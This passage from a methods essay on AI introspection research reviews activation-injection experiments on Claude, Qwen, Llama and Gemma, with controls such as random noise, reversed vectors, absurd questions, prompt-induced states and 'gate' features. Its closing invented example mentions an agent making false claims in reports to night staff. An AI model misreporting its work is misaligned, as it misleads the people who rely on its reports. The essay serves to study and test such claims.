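A direction for Tokyo should reverse the effect, and random directions should not reproduce it. A reversal would rule out the possibility that any injection favours Paris, perhaps because "Paris" is the more common word.

The injections must also be comparable in size. In one family of models, Wu and colleagues found that the same raw coefficient changed the activations by 12 to 27 per cent of their size, so they set the dose as a fixed fraction of that size. Even then, the effect rose with the dose and then fell as stronger injections disrupted the output. A dose test, like a filler test, should therefore cover a range.

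Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a random-direction control in 16 of their 24 conditions, replacing each concept vector with noise of equal size. Noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. In the condition where noise had the largest effect, it raised the probability by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. The size of the added vector therefore cannot explain most of the effect. But noise matches a concept vector in size and little else, just as random tokens match a prompt in length and little else, so another meaningful direction might still increase "yes" answers.

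If noise does nothing, that is reassuring for the claim that a model can report injected concepts, but it counts against the claim that a model notices any change to its activations. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 sometimes reported random vectors, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors that worked best, and then in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their direction reversed worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. In both cases, the words the model named showed no clear pattern, so these trials are at most evidence of detection, not identification.

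Comparing scores across concepts can test whether a model identifies the one that was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to choose the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine and read its preferences near the end of the network. With the correct framing and the explanatory document, it assigned 99.7 per cent to "programming" when that concept was injected. But it also assigned "programming" an average of 43.0 per cent across all nine injections, perhaps because it is a coding model. "Love" scored lower but was more specific, at 38.9 per cent when injected and 4.8 per cent on average. "Death" scored 5.9 per cent when injected, below its average of 10.7 per cent. The model could therefore identify some concepts but not others.

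### Asking about another model and absurd events

A bias towards "yes" might appear only in prompts that resemble the introspection prompt, so ordinary factual questions would miss it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested for such a bias in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. While steering the model, they showed it a conversation in which a researcher might have injected a thought into a different model, and asked whether this had happened. The conversation contained no evidence of an injection. At many of the steered layers, the model still answered yes about as often as when asked about itself.

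At other layers, the rate for introspection remained higher. The researchers also asked Qwen whether it could feel that it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At layer 30 and the highest steering strength, Qwen answered yes in 29 per cent of coherent responses about hands and 16.3 per cent of those about the cow. The comparable rates for injected thoughts were 30 to 60 per cent. Without steering, Qwen always correctly answered no to the cow question.

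Lederman and Mahowald take this lead as evidence of introspection. But a researcher can inject a vector into a model, while the other events are impossible or absurd, so a bias that grows with the plausibility of the question would put the answers in the same order. The question about another model is a better control here because it is just as plausible as the question about the model itself.

The designers later found a problem with that control. In an earlier version of the paper, they treated the gap between the two questions at early layers as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about another model quoted a whole conversation, which made it much longer. When they rewrote the long prompt so that the quoted model was the steered model itself, the rate of "yes" was also low at these layers. They concluded that length had produced the gap and withdrew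 their interpretation.

Length may not be the whole explanation, since the rewritten prompt also placed the experiment inside a quotation. Adding placebo text of equal length to the original prompt would separate the effect of length from that of the quotation. The rate of "yes" was much higher with a short prompt about another model than with the long one, but often still lower than when the prompt was about the model itself. The remaining gap again supports direct access, though Lederman and Mahowald are less confident than before because the result depends so much on the prompt.

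### Detecting something without knowing what

When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald infer that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying what it is, and then guesses a common, concrete word.

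The judge model that scored the answers accepted any guess close in meaning to the injected concept, so the wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated to it. This scoring rule does not explain why three-quarters of the wrong guesses were the same word.

Three further experiments on Qwen support the account. When the researchers put the concept's name in the model's previous reply, correct identification rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4 points. When they stopped steering before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept less often. Wrong guesses typically appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

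The results from Qwen-32B partly point the other way, because the model's activations still carried information about the concept after steering had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Across their 24 conditions, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), which suggests a shared ability, but they found no significant correlation on either of the larger models.

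### Injected or merely unusual?

In most of these experiments, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates them by adding a condition in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept, without anyone editing its activations. A model that detects injections specifically, rather than anything unusual, should not classify these trials as injections. Four open models often did, even when the prompt told them to distinguish prompting from injection.

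This is a severe test of the claim that the models detect injections as such, and the models did badly on it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that text also changes a model's activations, so a model might have access to its state and still mistake the source of the change. They did not run this condition on their own models.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the text's obvious meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. A model with general access to its activations should have done better, although it may have access only to directions it normally uses.

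### Changing the supposed mechanism

Researchers can also intervene on the process that supposedly produces the reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They identified "gates", internal features that promote the answer "no" and become less active after an injection. When they reset the gates in injected runs to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one in up to 25.1 per cent of those runs.

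The gates therefore help cause the reports. Resetting them had less effect on identification. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a detection claim, resetting the gates reduced how often the model named the right concept from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors work only by pushing the model along one direction that favours "yes". If they did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent. A single "yes" direction therefore cannot fully explain detection, though it may contribute.

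Training also affects whether a model reports an injected thought. Before assistant training, the base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected one. In the trained version, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. This makes it more plausible that denials learned in training suppress such reports in other models, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suspected.

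People can disagree about what to call a mechanism even when they understand it in detail. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints a warning whenever its activations exceed a certain size. It would detect many interventions, and we could trace exactly how, but it would not represent its own state in any richer sense. The gates in Gemma might be a more complicated version of such a program.

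### What the controls weakened

| Explanation for the "yes" answers | Evidence against it | Why it remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Injection favours "yes" on every question | Factual questions hardly changed on Claude or the larger open models | It accounts for the whole effect on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Injection favours "yes" on similar prompts | False and absurd claims got fewer "yes" answers at some layers | Questions about another model got as many at other layers |
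| Any disturbance of the same size has this effect | Noise had almost no effect on Qwen-32B | Noise is a poor match for a meaningful vector |
| The model detects anything unusual | Identifying a concept requires more than an alarm | An alarm could explain detection, and the concept could persist separately |
| The model monitors its own states as such | Four models confused prompts with injections | They might have misjudged only the source |

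The researchers broadly agree that some models' answers depend on injected activations in ways that a general bias towards "yes" does not explain. They disagree about whether detection uses the concept's content, and about whether any of this counts as introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" to mean accurate reports that depend on internal states unavailable to an outsider. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent those states as its own, and none of these experiments establishes that it does.

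### When to narrow a claim and when to drop it

Researchers should narrow a claim when the effect persists under the controls in only some conditions and they can describe those conditions without referring to the result. For example, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that, under some prompts, a model's answers and activations carry information about whether someone injected a concept and which one. Their evidence about the explanatory document supports only the narrower claim that its content helped Qwen-32B when the prompt described a technical intervention.

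A narrower claim is exploratory if the researchers chose its limits after seeing the data. Lederman and Mahowald ran some of their later experiments at settings where the rate of "yes" about another model was low. To confirm that introspection has an advantage at those settings, they would need to ask both questions again there with new concepts.

Researchers should drop an explanation when a matched control reproduces the effect in a test precise enough to reveal a difference that matters. For this reason, the yes-or-no answers of Llama 3.1 8B no longer support a claim of introspection. Researchers can still keep the observation. Lederman and Mahowald kept their measurements when they withdrew the claim of direct access, and Hahami and colleagues could still investigate how the same small model located an altered sentence.

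Before doing either, researchers should check that a failed repeat could have succeeded. When Wu and colleagues steered five models at one hand-picked layer and strength, between 25 and 88 per cent of concepts passed their test. When they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, between 71 and 100 per cent passed. A researcher who had tried only the hand-picked setting might have concluded that some of the models could hardly be steered.

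If researchers respond to each failed test by excluding another model or wording from their claim, the claim eventually predicts nothing beyond the original result. They should then report that result as an unexplained observation.

In the invented example, suppose the people prompt reduces false claims just as much when the night staff will check every file themselves. The researcher should then drop the explanation that the agent is responding to the staff's reliance on the report, even if the prompt works on every model. If the prompt works on only one of three models, but the reduction disappears when the staff will check every file, the researcher can keep the explanation for that model and should name the model in the claim.
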